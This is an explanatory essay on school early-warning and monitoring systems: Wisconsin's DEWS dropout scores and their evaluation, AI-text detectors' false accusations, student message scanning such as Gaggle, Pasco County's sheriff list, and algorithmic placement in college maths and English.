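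This explanation assumes that The Markup's error rate is the share of eventual graduates whom DEWS had flagged. If it is instead the share of flagged students who graduated, the two findings are harder to reconcile, because Perdomo and colleagues show that White students graduated more often than non-White students with the same score.

If the label brings help, non-White students wait longer for it than White students at the same risk. If it mostly brings stigma, as some students told The Markup, more non-White students bear it because of false alarms. Perdomo and colleagues recommend correcting the scores so that students at equal risk get equal scores. In the example, this would fix the order, but false alarms would stay unequal as long as the risk did. It is not known whether DEWS widened Wisconsin's racial gaps.

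### Did the high-risk label help students graduate?

If schools help students labelled high-risk and the help works, the label should become less accurate, because students who would have dropped out will graduate. Comparing all high-risk students with everyone else can't show whether this happens, since the two groups differ in almost every respect. Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off.

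Suppose two students, Maya and Ben, have scores plus margin of 0.784 and 0.786. They are practically identical, and one more correct answer on a maths test might have reversed their order. But Maya is labelled "high" and Ben "moderate", so the school should attend to Maya first. If students like Maya graduate more often than students like Ben, the label is the most likely reason.

The researchers started with districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. From those districts they kept only the students whose score plus margin was within 0.01 of the threshold, which left 1,888. Even in this narrow band, students with higher scores may graduate more often, so a plain comparison of averages would mix up the effect of the label with the effect of being a slightly stronger student. To separate them, the researchers fitted a straight line on each side of the threshold, using one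 equation:

graduated = a + τ × H + b × (u − 0.785) × H + c × (u − 0.785)

*graduated* is 1 if the student graduated and 0 if not, *u* is the score plus margin, and *H* is 1 for a high-risk label and 0 for a moderate one. The terms with *b* and *c* give each line its own slope. Those terms are zero at the threshold, so τ is the gap between the two lines there, the estimated effect of the label.

The method fails if something other than the label changes at the threshold. The researchers checked whether students bunched just to one side of it, which would suggest that somebody had adjusted scores to get a particular label, and found that they didn't. Students on the two sides were also similar in attendance, family income, race and rates of disability.

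The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 11.6. The estimate for the step from low to moderate risk was 2.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.1).

A gain of 4.8 points would be impressive, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the estimate is fragile. It fell to 2.4 points when the researchers doubled the width of the band, which brought in 3,461 students. For non-White students alone it was 1.8 points, though with so few students that the difference may be chance. They also predicted graduation from the students' data, with and without the DEWS scores and labels. If the labels had changed what happened to students, including them should have improved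 the predictions, but it made practically no difference.

The Markup described the then unpublished study as finding that DEWS had no effect on graduation rates for high-risk students. That overstates the finding, because the data fit a 10-point gain as well as they fit a small loss. García Mathewson wrote more accurately in the outlet's later newsletter, *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, that the researchers could not rule out zero effect.

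The estimate also applies only to students near the threshold and may not hold for a student with a score of 0.3. A counsellor who ignored the labels and worked down the list of scores would treat Maya and Ben alike, so the method could give an effect of zero even if the list was useful. The estimate could also be too high. If the counsellor took time away from Ben to help Maya, it counts Ben's loss as part of Maya's gain.

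Even if the label raised the graduation rate of all 7,150 high-risk students by the full 4.8 percentage points, only about 340 more students would graduate. So most of the 5,000 false alarms were students who would have graduated anyway.

Districts' poor use of the system may partly explain the weak result. About two-thirds of districts logged on each year, but only 38% of the 80 that responded to an informal survey by The Markup used the predictions. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" said Sara Croney, a district superintendent. This is a reason to expect more from a better-run system, but it doesn't show that DEWS was suitable as Wisconsin ran it. The burden of proof is on the state, and an estimated benefit that may be zero more easily justifies a cheap, harmless measure than one that wrongly labels 5,000 students.

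### What randomised trials found

Trials that randomly assign whole schools give stronger evidence about early-warning systems in general. One trial, by Faria and colleagues, covered 73 high schools in three Midwestern states, about half of which introduced an early-warning system. The Institute of Education Sciences, the US education department's research arm, published it in 2017. According to Perdomo and colleagues, after a year the schools with the system had slightly less chronic absence, but no fewer suspensions or students with low grades. The American Institutes for Research, which developed the system and ran the trial, also reports in *New Study Shows Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System Helps Get Students* that fewer students failed courses. One year was too short to measure graduation.

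A second trial, *An Efficacy Study of a Ninth-Grade Early Warning Indicator Intervention* (Mac Iver, Stein and colleagues, 2019), covered 41 high schools in one state. The treatment schools got a half-time staff member to monitor ninth-graders' warning signs and organise help. The intervention had no significant effect on the attendance rate or the share of course credits earned, the two outcomes chosen in advance, but chronic absence was again lower. Reducing chronic absence is therefore the best-supported benefit of early-warning systems. Both trials tested simple indicators along with staff and procedures for acting on them, so neither shows that a complex model is needed.

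A much larger trial in Guatemala tested more directly what a list of names adds. The World Bank's *Guatemala* (2025) reports that nearly 40% of sixth-graders there drop out before completing ninth grade. The trial's registered design, *Early Warning Systems for dropout prevention* (Adelman, Haimovich and Vazquez, 2019), divided 4,000 primary schools into four groups. One got nothing, one got training and a short manual, and one got the training plus a list of at-risk students. The last group also got reminders, and its successful principals got public recognition. The difference in dropout between the second and third groups measures the effect of the list. *Unpacking Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in a Large-Scale Dropout-Prevention Experiment* (Dee, Gibbs and colleagues, 2026) summarises the trial's result as modest short-run reductions in dropout, but this describes the whole programme,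 not the lists in particular.

Dee and colleagues ran their own trial of support for students flagged as at risk. They used a simple rule to find 2,528 ninth-graders in two poor urban districts who had at least two of six risk factors, such as poor attendance or failed courses. A randomly selected group were offered a full-time case manager, tutoring, contact with their families and help finding work. This is far more than most schools can offer a flagged student, yet the effect on graduation was small and statistically insignificant. It also varied widely. In one district, the estimate was large and positive for one year group and negative for the next. The more successful group had started the programme on entering ninth grade and had participated more in tutoring.

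A rule that a clerk could apply with a spreadsheet found 2,528 eligible students, nearly four for each of the programme's 650 or so places, so the programme was not limited by a shortage of eligible students.

### Would school-level data do as well?

Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could direct help just as well without scoring individual students. Using the same method and the same former students, they trained two new models, one on all the available data and the other only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores, spending per student and local incomes. The second model therefore gave nearly the same score to everyone in the same environment. They then tested both models on about 40,000 students not used in training and looked at the 11% with the lowest scores, the same share that DEWS labelled high risk.

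Of the students the full model picked, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those the school-level model picked. The 68% is close to the rate for students DEWS had labelled high risk, so a model using only facts about schools picked a group about as much at risk as the one DEWS identified.

The argument that this makes individual scores unnecessary assumes that help adds the same amount to the graduation chance of any student who isn't almost certain to graduate. If that amount is 5 percentage points, 7,150 places produce about 360 extra graduates whichever model fills them. One group starts at 61% and the other at 68%, so both have plenty of room to improve. Perdomo and colleagues show that the same holds for any effect within their confidence interval.

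But help may work differently. Suppose instead that it rescues one in ten of the students who would otherwise not graduate:

| | Full model | School-level model |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 7,150 | 7,150 |
| Would not graduate without help | 2,790 | 2,290 |
| Rescued by a flat 5-point gain | 360 | 360 |
| Rescued if help saves one in ten | 280 | 230 |

Under this second assumption, the full model would produce 50 more graduates per grade, and the school-level approach would need about a fifth more places to match it. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that the school-level group might even respond better, because its students attend more often and have higher test scores, which puts them closer to graduating. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

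School-level targeting is less intrusive. The state would not have to enter a child's race, disability or suspensions into a model, and no child would get a label. It can also direct help that individual scores cannot, such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. The grants that the department requested in 2011 would have sent money to districts like theirs without any prediction.

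Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union, quoted by García Mathewson, recommends "using aggregate data where aggregate data will fulfill the purpose", which is close to the necessity test.

The result depends on how segregated Wisconsin is. Students at the same school tend to have similar backgrounds and similar chances of graduating, so knowing a student's school tells you most of what can be known about their chances. Perdomo and colleagues think the result may hold in similar Midwestern states such as Minnesota or Illinois, but they warn against applying it to places with a very different make-up, such as New York City. In a district where every school has a mix of rich and poor students, school averages would be nearly useless for choosing whom to help.

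### When individual scores are worth having

School-level targeting also misses a student like Joel if he attends a good school. In the test data, 10% of students were outside the school-level high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. In a full grade, that would be about 6,500 students. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these students' schools have more resources and fewer students in difficulty, so staff are more likely to notice them. That will be true of some schools, but an individual score can identify these students even where staff don't notice them.

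Individual models can also be clearly better than the alternatives. In *Predicting School Dropout with Administrative Data*, Adelman, Haimovich and colleagues built models for Guatemala and Honduras that correctly identified 80% of the sixth-graders who would drop out before lower secondary school. The models were more accurate than other common ways of targeting help.

Recent theory explains part of the disagreement. In a 2024 model by Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, individual targeting beats group targeting only when inequality between groups is low and the budget is large. Jacobsen and Kohli (2026), in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, extend the model and find that group targeting is also better when data is expensive, average welfare is low and individual need is hard to predict. The reasoning is easiest to see from a limit on how much benefit group targeting can waste:

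wasted places ≤ places × share of students in the chosen schools who have little to gain

If a state has 100 places for extra help and gives them all to a school where 90% of students need it, about 10 places go to students who don't. With thousands of places, the state must include schools where most students are fine, and the waste grows until better information about individuals is worth paying for. But Wisconsin already collected the data it used, so individual scores cost less there than in the theory's unfavourable cases.

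Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025), in *Who Pays the RENT?*, reach the opposite conclusion about preventing evictions in and around St. Louis, even though the city is one of the most segregated in the United States. They estimated what outreach workers could achieve with enough time to visit every property in three neighbourhoods of St. Louis County. If a visit cuts the chance of eviction by 30%, visiting them all would prevent about 12 evictions, while spending the same effort on high-risk addresses would prevent about 67.

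One reason for the difference is that Shirali and colleagues assume that whoever hands out the help already knows which people are doing well and skips them. Mashiat and colleagues accept that this can be true in schools, where staff know their students, but a door-to-door canvasser lacks that knowledge. Eviction is also rare even in risky neighbourhoods, so most untargeted visits achieve nothing. By contrast, almost a third of students in the Wisconsin schools picked by the school-level model would not graduate on time. A state considering individual scores should therefore find out how mixed its schools are and how much their staff already know.

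Schools can also use individual data without a complex model. A school that receives ten mentors because of its low graduation rate still has to choose ten students. In the Wisconsin data, attendance improved the school-level predictions more than any other individual fact. It reduced the error by about 4 percentage points, while all the individual facts together reduced it by 10. The DEWS dashboard already rated attendance separately by counting absences, with 12.5 to 20 days as moderate risk and more than 20 as high. Joel, with 14 absences, would have been rated at moderate risk, and his counsellor could have explained why in one sentence.

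*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares a simple model with a complex one, using German data on who would stay unemployed longest. The simple model, a decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper, found between 1% and 8% fewer of the people most at risk. The paper also includes a mathematical analysis that compares a small improvement in prediction with an equally small increase in the number of people an office can see. Seeing more people helps more in the range where most real systems operate. Better prediction matters most when a system explains almost none of the differences between people, or nearly all of them.

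This result does not fully apply to schools, because the analysis assumes that false alarms do no harm. Helping more students is a good substitute for better prediction only if the help doesn't harm those who don't need it.

Waiting for better predictions also delays help. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) uses a simulation to show that when inequality is high, helping people early using less accurate predictions can do more good than waiting. Perdomo and colleagues point out that facts about schools and districts are available when a child first enrols, while early-warning systems have usually produced their first scores in fifth or sixth grade. A state could therefore start helping the worst-off schools years before it had a useful score for any of their students.

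### What Wisconsin has done since

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told district administrators in a letter that it was pausing DEWS and a related system for college and career readiness, and would withdraw both systems' data starting on 12 October 2023. The department wanted to explore tools that met the current needs of schools and students, and did not mention the study or The Markup's investigation. Districts were to keep using local data to prevent dropouts. In August 2026 the department still said on its website that it was evaluating the future of both systems.

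In 2024–25, after the withdrawal of DEWS, 92% of Wisconsin students graduated on time, the highest rate since the current measure began in 2009–10, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI’s WISEdash Public Portal*. This doesn't show that the system was useless, because most of those students started ninth grade in 2021, when counsellors could still look up their scores. The first class to start ninth grade after the withdrawal is due to graduate in 2028.

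## What an alert sets in motion: support, surveillance or punishment

Most of Wisconsin's high-risk labels were false alarms, but the harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond to it. A student can easily decline if a counsellor offers him a tutor he doesn't need, but he is seriously harmed if a police officer sees his score and starts visiting his home. A school therefore has to justify its response to an alert as well as the alert itself, and a score accurate enough for one response may be much too inaccurate for another.

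### A ladder of responses

Let p be the share of flagged students who really need the response, B the benefit to each of them, and C the harm to each student flagged by mistake. Acting on every flag does more good than harm only if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C)

If tutoring helps a student who needs it ten times as much as it harms one who doesn't, offering it to flagged students does more good than harm overall when more than 1 flag in 11 is right. For a response whose harm equals its benefit, more than half the flags must be right, and if the harm is nine times the benefit, more than nine in ten must be. The simple risk-factor rule for ninth-graders was right for about 22% of the students it flagged, which is accurate enough to justify offering tutoring but not a more harmful response.

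Ordered roughly by what a mistake costs the student, the options look like this:

| Response | Cost of a mistake | What the school should know first |
|---|---|---|
| Message home | An awkward evening | That the flag finds students in difficulty more often than chance would |
| Conversation | Twenty minutes and some embarrassment | Also which facts produced the flag |
| Extra teaching | An elective or free time for a term | That this student lacks the skill, and that the teaching works |
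| Formal plan | A lasting label, repeated meetings | Several kinds of evidence, including the student's own account |
| Discipline | Suspension, a record, perhaps a lost place | What the student did, proved without the score |
| Referral to police, social services or psychiatric care | Arrest or a forced examination | Specific signs of danger or crime, judged by a trained person who knows the context |

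The right-hand column is a judgement, not a legal standard, and the order won't suit every family. A message home that reveals a gay student's private writing to hostile parents may harm the student more than a detention would.

The formula doesn't work for discipline. Even a very accurate risk score could not justify suspending Joel, because it forecasts something he hasn't done. The formula also fails for the most serious responses, because the benefit of preventing a school shooting is so large that almost any flag would seem to justify calling the police. The necessity test limits those responses. If a phone call to a parent would show that a message was a joke, the school doesn't need the police to find that out. But if an alert describes an immediate danger, there may be no time for the phone call.

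### Does light outreach help?

Weak evidence can justify the mildest responses to an alert, such as a message or a call, because they take few resources and mistakes are easy to undo. A school still needs some reason to think that these responses make a difference.

Some of the best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Philadelphia, published in 2018, in which Todd Rogers and Avi Feller sent letters to the families of students at risk of high absence. The trial included about 28,000 households, some of which received no letters. Parents tend to underestimate how much school their own child has missed, and the most effective letters corrected this mistake. Those letters reduced the number of chronically absent students by 10% or more.

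Universities have had less success. TASO, a British centre for evidence on higher education, commissioned randomised trials at Nottingham Trent and Sheffield Hallam universities. At Sheffield Hallam, TASO says, the software raised an alert when a student had not engaged with the course, online or in person, for 14 consecutive days of term. Half the trial groups got an email about available support, and the others got the email and a phone call. Engagement afterwards was practically identical between the two, according to Wonkhe, a higher-education news site. Yet in an earlier pilot at Sheffield Hallam, only 6% of students thought the call was no use at all, so students' opinion of a response is a poor guide to its effect.

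Every student in those two trials got at least the email, so the results can't show whether the email helped. They do suggest that a university has little reason to pay for the calls if its only aim is to raise engagement.

TASO's *Improving student wellbeing using analytics* (2026) brings together three more randomised trials, at East Anglia, Northumbria and Staffordshire, which tested light nudges to students with low engagement. Wonkhe judged them bluntly in the headline *Nudge emails don’t work but humans do*. The human support it refers to came from two small projects, one offering gym and art sessions and the other, at a different university, one-to-one coaching. The American trial that gave flagged ninth-graders a full-time case manager found a small and uncertain effect on graduation, which is a reason not to assume that human support works.

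One possible reason for the difference is that the Philadelphia letters told parents something they didn't know, how many days their child had missed, whereas a student who hasn't logged on for two weeks already knows it. TASO's review of earlier research concluded that outreach after an alert can work but depends heavily on context and design. So there is a decent case for sending Joel's parents a letter saying he has missed 14 days, and a weaker one for sending Joel an automatic email saying support is available.

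### What the label itself does

An alert also affects what adults expect of a student. In the 1960s the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the school principal Lenore Jacobson told teachers at a California elementary school that a test had identified children who were about to bloom intellectually. They had picked the names at random. By the end of the year the named children in the first two grades had gained more IQ points than their classmates, though those in higher grades mostly had not.

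Psychologists have argued about that experiment ever since. In a 2005 review, Lee Jussim and Kent Harber concluded that teachers' expectations are sometimes self-fulfilling, but that the effects are usually small and more likely to fade than to build up. They left open the possibility of larger effects on students from stigmatised groups, whom risk models also flag most often.

This research is only indirect evidence about risk scores. Wrongly labeling a student a "bloomer" is the opposite of a false alarm, and teachers may trust a percentage from a state computer system more, or less, than a researcher's tip. Wisconsin's comparison of students on either side of the threshold gives no sign that the high-risk label did great harm, but it measured the combined effect of the label and any help that came with it. Some students there told The Markup that the label brought stigma.

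Even a small harm matters when most labels are false alarms. Every labelled student risks facing lower expectations, but only those whose schools act on the label can benefit. A label that staff can see and nobody acts on is the worst combination. Schools can avoid much of this harm by showing the counsellor "missed 14 days, failed two courses" instead of "high risk", and by not showing the alert to every teacher. The facts also make it clearer what to discuss with the student.

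### Accusations of cheating

AI-text detectors also produce a score, but it is about something the student may already have done, and schools often respond with discipline. The software compares statistical patterns in an essay with those typical of human and AI writing.

*Who Wrote This?* (2026) considers an instructor who pastes an essay into an AI detector and gets the result "98% AI-generated". The number could mean the probability that AI generated the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the fraction of the text that resembles AI writing. None of these is the probability that the student broke the rules, which also depends on how many students break them.

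In a hypothetical set of 1,000 essays, AI wrote 100, and a detector flags 90 of those 100. If the detector also flags 1% of the 900 essays that students wrote themselves, it wrongly flags 9 essays, and about 91% of its flags are correct. If it flags 10% of those 900 essays, half of its flags are wrong.

In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven early AI detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the rate fell to 11.6%, so students who used ChatGPT this way would have been less likely to be flagged than those who didn't. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) cites this study and another early test, in which none of 14 tools reached 80% accuracy, and concludes that treating AI use as detectable misconduct is a fragile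 approach.

That evidence is old, and the best detectors have improved a lot. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial products, GPTZero and Pangram, on admissions essays written before ChatGPT existed. Both very rarely labeled these essays "AI". But both also have labels for "mixed" writing, and counting those as AI use raised the false-positive rates. Counting them and also accepting less confident results multiplied GPTZero's rate by about ten. An instructor who accuses students on the basis of a "mixed" label is therefore using a much less accurate detector than the one advertised.

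The rules are also least clear for "mixed" texts. A student who gets help with the wording of her own analysis may have done nothing forbidden, while one who has the model write everything usually has. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), commercial detectors with a threshold of 0.5 often flag both. Editing by a person can also change a text's score. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic documents before and after professional English editing. AI scores fell on some of its 13 detectors and rose on others, but the shift was large enough to matter in practice for only 7.

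Errors also accumulate. With a false-positive rate of 1% per essay, a student who honestly writes 20 essays has about an 18% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a student whose style resembles AI's will write that way every time. Such a student may get several false flags, which a disciplinary panel could easily mistake for a pattern of cheating.

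For the same reason, a second detector's agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. In the 2023 test, all seven detectors flagged the same 18 of the 91 essays. If they had made their mistakes independently, there would have been at most about 3 essays that all seven flagged.

A clear "AI" result from a good detector is a fair reason for a conversation in which the student shows her drafts and explains her argument. Disciplining her requires further evidence, from that conversation or elsewhere. Even a conversation can distress students, who worry about false accusations. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* cites British surveys in which women worried about this more than men.

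### Software that reads students' messages

An alert from monitoring software can lead to support, surveillance or punishment, sometimes within an hour. Gaggle, one of the largest suppliers, scans students' emails, documents, chats and images for signs of self-harm, violence or bullying. *Beyond the Classroom* (Cai, 2026) reports that Gaggle reaches more than 5.8 million students in over 1,500 American school districts. Its competitor GoGuardian had products in over 7,000 schools or districts in 2021, according to a Senate investigation cited in Fortune (2025).

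*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that monitor students online for schools. Twelve said they monitored students around the clock, including outside school, and only six said they had people who reviewed the alerts. Two offered a crisis service whose staff could contact the police at their own discretion, which takes the choice of response away from the school.

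#### How often the alerts are wrong

Companies do not disclose their false-alarm rates, so the best figures come from school districts' records. In Lawrence, Kansas, the monitoring software Gaggle sent more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. In *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, written for the Associated Press, Lurye (2025) found that school officials judged almost two-thirds of these alerts to be non-issues, including more than 200 triggered by homework. The principal's office called in students from a photography class over suspected nudity in pictures that the software had already deleted. Some students had copies, which showed that the alarm was false. The district later adjusted the settings.

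Bryan and Lurye report that Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, in a year, about 10% of enrolment. The evidence on GoGuardian is thinner. In *Your Kids Are Being Watched*, Jackson (2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found that GoGuardian raised more false alarms than accurate ones and flagged Bible verses because they contained the word "naked".

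Lawrence's alerts were wrong about as often as Wisconsin's high-risk labels. But a message scanner also burdens the students it never flags, because it scans what every student writes. Its alerts can also lead to much harsher responses.

#### From a joke to a cell

In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee joked in a school chat about killing Mexicans on Thursday, in reply to friends who had been teasing her about her complexion and calling her Mexican. Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother says they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court then put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the incident as "a teachable moment".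 Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which left staff little room to try a milder response first.

A case from Arizona is in some ways worse, because the school knew the context before it decided how to respond. In *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron*, Dunn (2026) describes a student in the Marana district who was drafting an email to his teacher about a bad grade. He typed a tasteless joke about shooting up the school, read it aloud to his mother and deleted it. Within an hour the principal phoned his mother, who explained that it was a joke. Her son had a clean disciplinary record, but the school suspended him. Dunn clearly sides with the family, whose lawsuit is still before a state trial court.

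In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation for mental health, or about one alert in seven. Some of those students may have been in great danger. Lurye quotes a civil-rights lawyer as saying that a very high number of children remember such examinations as traumatic. Judging how many of these decisions were right would require knowing what happened to the students afterwards.

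#### The case for monitoring

Supporters argue that because a death can't be undone, 99 unnecessary conversations are justified if one alert in a hundred leads an adult to a child who is about to attempt suicide. Lawrence officials say the technology detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A counsellor in Vancouver told The Hechinger Report that families often don't know their child is struggling, and that the alerts let the school start offering help. Another counsellor, quoted by Bryan and Lurye, valued even the less serious alerts because they let her meet students she might not otherwise have met.

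This is a strong argument for talking with students, but not for arresting or suspending them, because almost all of the benefit comes from an adult finding out in time.

However, the evidence that lives have been saved is weak. A count of detected threats doesn't show how many students would have come to harm without the software, since a friend or teacher might have raised the alarm. Bryan and Lurye report that no independent research shows monitoring measurably lowers student suicide rates. According to Jackson, a 2023 study by the research organisation RAND found little evidence that the tools prevent suicide.

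Part of the trouble is that suicide is rare. Suppose that 10 students in 100,000 die by suicide each year and that monitoring prevents a fifth of these deaths. A district with 20,000 students would expect 2 deaths a year without the software and 1.6 with it, a difference it could never detect, so its officials would have no way to find out whether the software works. Among 5.8 million students, monitoring would reduce the expected deaths from 580 to 464, and a careful comparison of districts that adopted the software at different times could detect that difference. Suppliers have had enough customers for such a study for years. Because the burden of proof is on those who want to monitor students, the lack of such a study counts against them.

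The effect may also shrink as students learn about the software. The Vancouver counsellor called Gaggle "good for catching suicide and self-harm" but added that students find a workaround once they know about the flags. Gaggle then misses students who switch to a private phone but continues to monitor everyone else. Monitoring also creates a security risk. Vancouver officials accidentally gave reporters links to screenshots of students' flagged writing, and the screenshots were not password-protected.

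Camera systems that look for weapons raise the same questions. One district's system identified six real firearms, while a similar one elsewhere took a bag of chips for a weapon and brought in the police, according to Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*

Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence district in August 2025, alleging that the surveillance violated their privacy and press freedom. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the district quietly replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, during the case. Student journalists waited months for the documents they requested about the switch, and a federal judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of their legal fees. A jury trial on the surveillance itself is due in January 2027.

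### Pasco County

In 2020 the Tampa Bay Times revealed that the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, kept a secret list of 420 children who it thought could "fall into a life of crime". The school district had given the office access to an early-warning system that was built for a very different purpose and tracked every student's grades, attendance and behaviour. The office combined this data with state child-welfare records and its own files, then gave each child one of four labels, from "on track" to "critical", in 16 categories.

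Getting one D, missing school three times in a quarter, or having been a victim of abuse was enough for an "at risk" label. Joel would have qualified on two of these grounds, because he failed two courses and, with 14 absences over four quarters, must have missed at least four days in one quarter.

Neither the children nor their parents knew who was on the list. The schools superintendent said he hadn't known the office was using school data this way, although the district was paying it $2.3 million a year for 32 deputies in its schools. The office said the list only helped those deputies offer mentoring and resources, and gave fishing trips and free clothes as examples. But in its manual, the office also told deputies to look for "the seeds of criminal activity" in their relationships with students.

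Preventing crime and mentoring students are both legitimate aims, but the list fails the later tests for both. David Kennedy, a criminologist whose research the manual cited, said the method would flag many children, the vast majority of whom would never get into serious trouble. The school's counsellors already had the grades and attendance records and could have offered mentoring without telling the police that an abused child was a potential offender.

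The sheriff, Chris Nocco, denied using predictive policing or relying on grades, attendance or discipline to identify future criminals, but his denial is hard to reconcile with the manual. In May 2021, during a federal investigation into the data sharing, the district and the sheriff agreed to end school officers' access to student data, including the early-warning labels. An analyst on the schools' threat-assessment team kept access, according to ClickOrlando's *Florida sheriff, school board revise plan to access student data amid investigation* (2021). The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, had already concluded that the office's use of the records broke federal student-privacy law and its contract with the schools.

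The lawsuit that later made the news was about a separate list the office kept of "prolific offenders". The office based this list mainly on criminal histories and repeatedly sent deputies to the homes of people on it. In a petition, the Southern Poverty Law Center described the programme for at-risk youth as "related but independent". One plaintiff, Robert Jones, told FOX 13 that deputies came to his home hundreds of times in a year and arrested his teenage son 16 times.

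The case ended in December 2024 with a payment of $105,000 and a promise not to bring the offender programme back. Wilson's *Case Closed* (2024), written for the plaintiffs' lawyers, says that the sheriff admitted violating the Constitution. The Institute for Justice's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) acknowledges that the home visits went beyond what the law allows any visitor and interfered with family life and liberty, but also records that the sheriff denies liability and that the court had not found the written policies unconstitutional on their face. His office called the settlement "strictly a financial decision".

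The settlement does not mention the list built from school records, so it sets no limit on what a police force may do with a school's risk labels. Families also had trouble finding out what the office had done. According to Southern Legal Counsel, which brought the case, a Florida appeals court ruled in May 2025 that the office had broken the state's public-records law by refusing to release any records on the wider programme, even with the names removed.

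## Placement and grading: weighing gains against errors that are hard to undo

A student who spends a year in the wrong maths course can't get that year back, so a placement error is harder to put right than an unnecessary phone call. When software decides who may take a course, or which grade a student takes to a university, the balance test has to weigh the harm of letting in a student who then fails against the harm of keeping out a student who would have passed.

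### Where to put the cut-off

Lena, an invented student, is starting at a community college, a two-year public college that admits almost anyone who has finished high school. The college can put her straight into college-level maths or first make her take a remedial course, which costs tuition but doesn't count towards a degree. Software estimates that she has a 40% chance of passing the college-level course.

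Call that chance p. Let c1 be the cost of placing a student in the higher course who then fails it, which includes the wasted fees and the fail on her record. Let c2 be the cost of holding back a student who would have passed, which includes a lost term and the risk that she never gets any further. The same weighing of mistakes that showed when to act on an alert gives the rule for placement. The higher course is the better choice when letting the student in has a lower expected cost than holding her back:

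(1 − p) × c1 < p × c2

which is the same as

p > c1 / (c1 + c2)

Suppose the college thinks that holding back a capable student is three times as bad as letting in one who fails, so c1 is 1 and c2 is 3. The cut-off is then 0.25, and Lena goes into college-level maths. If the college swaps the two values, the cut-off is 0.75 and she goes into the remedial course, even though her record and the software's estimate are the same.

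Choosing the cut-off is therefore a value judgement. Data can show how many students drop out after failing a course, but not how bad a failed course is compared with a lost term. A department that has to report its pass rate will tend to worry more about failures, while a student who is paying for every term may worry more about the delay.

A department can also use the formula to work out how its current cut-off weighs the two errors. A cut-off of t implies that c1 is t / (1 − t) times c2, so requiring a 70% chance of passing means treating a failure as 2.3 times as bad as a needless delay. Departments might choose a different cut-off if they saw this ratio.

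The rule depends on two assumptions, which an experiment in New York tested. The first is that the estimate of p is right even for the kinds of students the college has never let into the higher course. The second is that a student who would fail that course is better off starting in the remedial one.

### The seven-college experiment

In *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students*, Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez (2024) compared placement by algorithm with placement by test at seven community colleges of the State University of New York. The usual test was ACCUPLACER, the most widely used computerised multiple-choice placement exam in the United States. The researchers built a separate model for each college and subject from earlier students' records. Each model used high school grades, years since leaving school, type of diploma and, at all but one college, ACCUPLACER scores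 to estimate a student's chance of getting at least a C.

These models were crude, partly because the colleges' software could handle little more than a weighted sum, but they used more information than test scores alone. Test scores explained about 10% of the variation in who passed college maths and less than 1% in English, and high school grades typically added another 10 percentage points in each subject.

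Faculty at each college chose the cut-offs from a spreadsheet that showed how many students each option would let in and how many of those would probably pass. In the study's hypothetical example, the test lets 40% of students into college-level English, and 60% of those admitted pass. A cut-off of 0.45 would let in 75% of students and keep the pass rate the same. Faculty mostly chose cut-offs that kept pass rates unchanged. That goal is understandable, but it fixes the ratio of c1 to c2 without anyone having to discuss it.

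Between 2016 and 2018 a computer randomly assigned each new student to one system or the other, and neither students nor their teachers knew which. The trial's registration, *Using Predictive Analytics to Track Students* (2021), lists 12,544 students, and the latest analysis includes 12,526 of them. The researchers registered the trial after the placements had ended, so the registration isn't evidence that they chose in advance which outcomes to measure.

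The algorithm moved 15% of its students up a level in maths and 8% down. In English it moved 49% up and 6% down. These were the effects in the first term:

| | Placed by test | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Placed in college-level maths | 37.6% | +6.6 points |
| Enrolled in it | 28.0% | +2.6 points |
| Passed it | 15.5% | +1.9 points |
| Placed in college-level English | 49.2% | +32.2 points |
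| Enrolled in it | 47.1% | +13.6 points |
| Passed it | 29.2% | +7.0 points |

Enrolment rose less than placement because students did not have to take the course in their first term.

For every 100 students, the English algorithm led about 14 more to enrol in the college-level course. Seven more passed it, and nearly seven more enrolled without passing. This is an excellent trade if a needless delay is three times as bad as a failure, and a poor one if the reverse is true.

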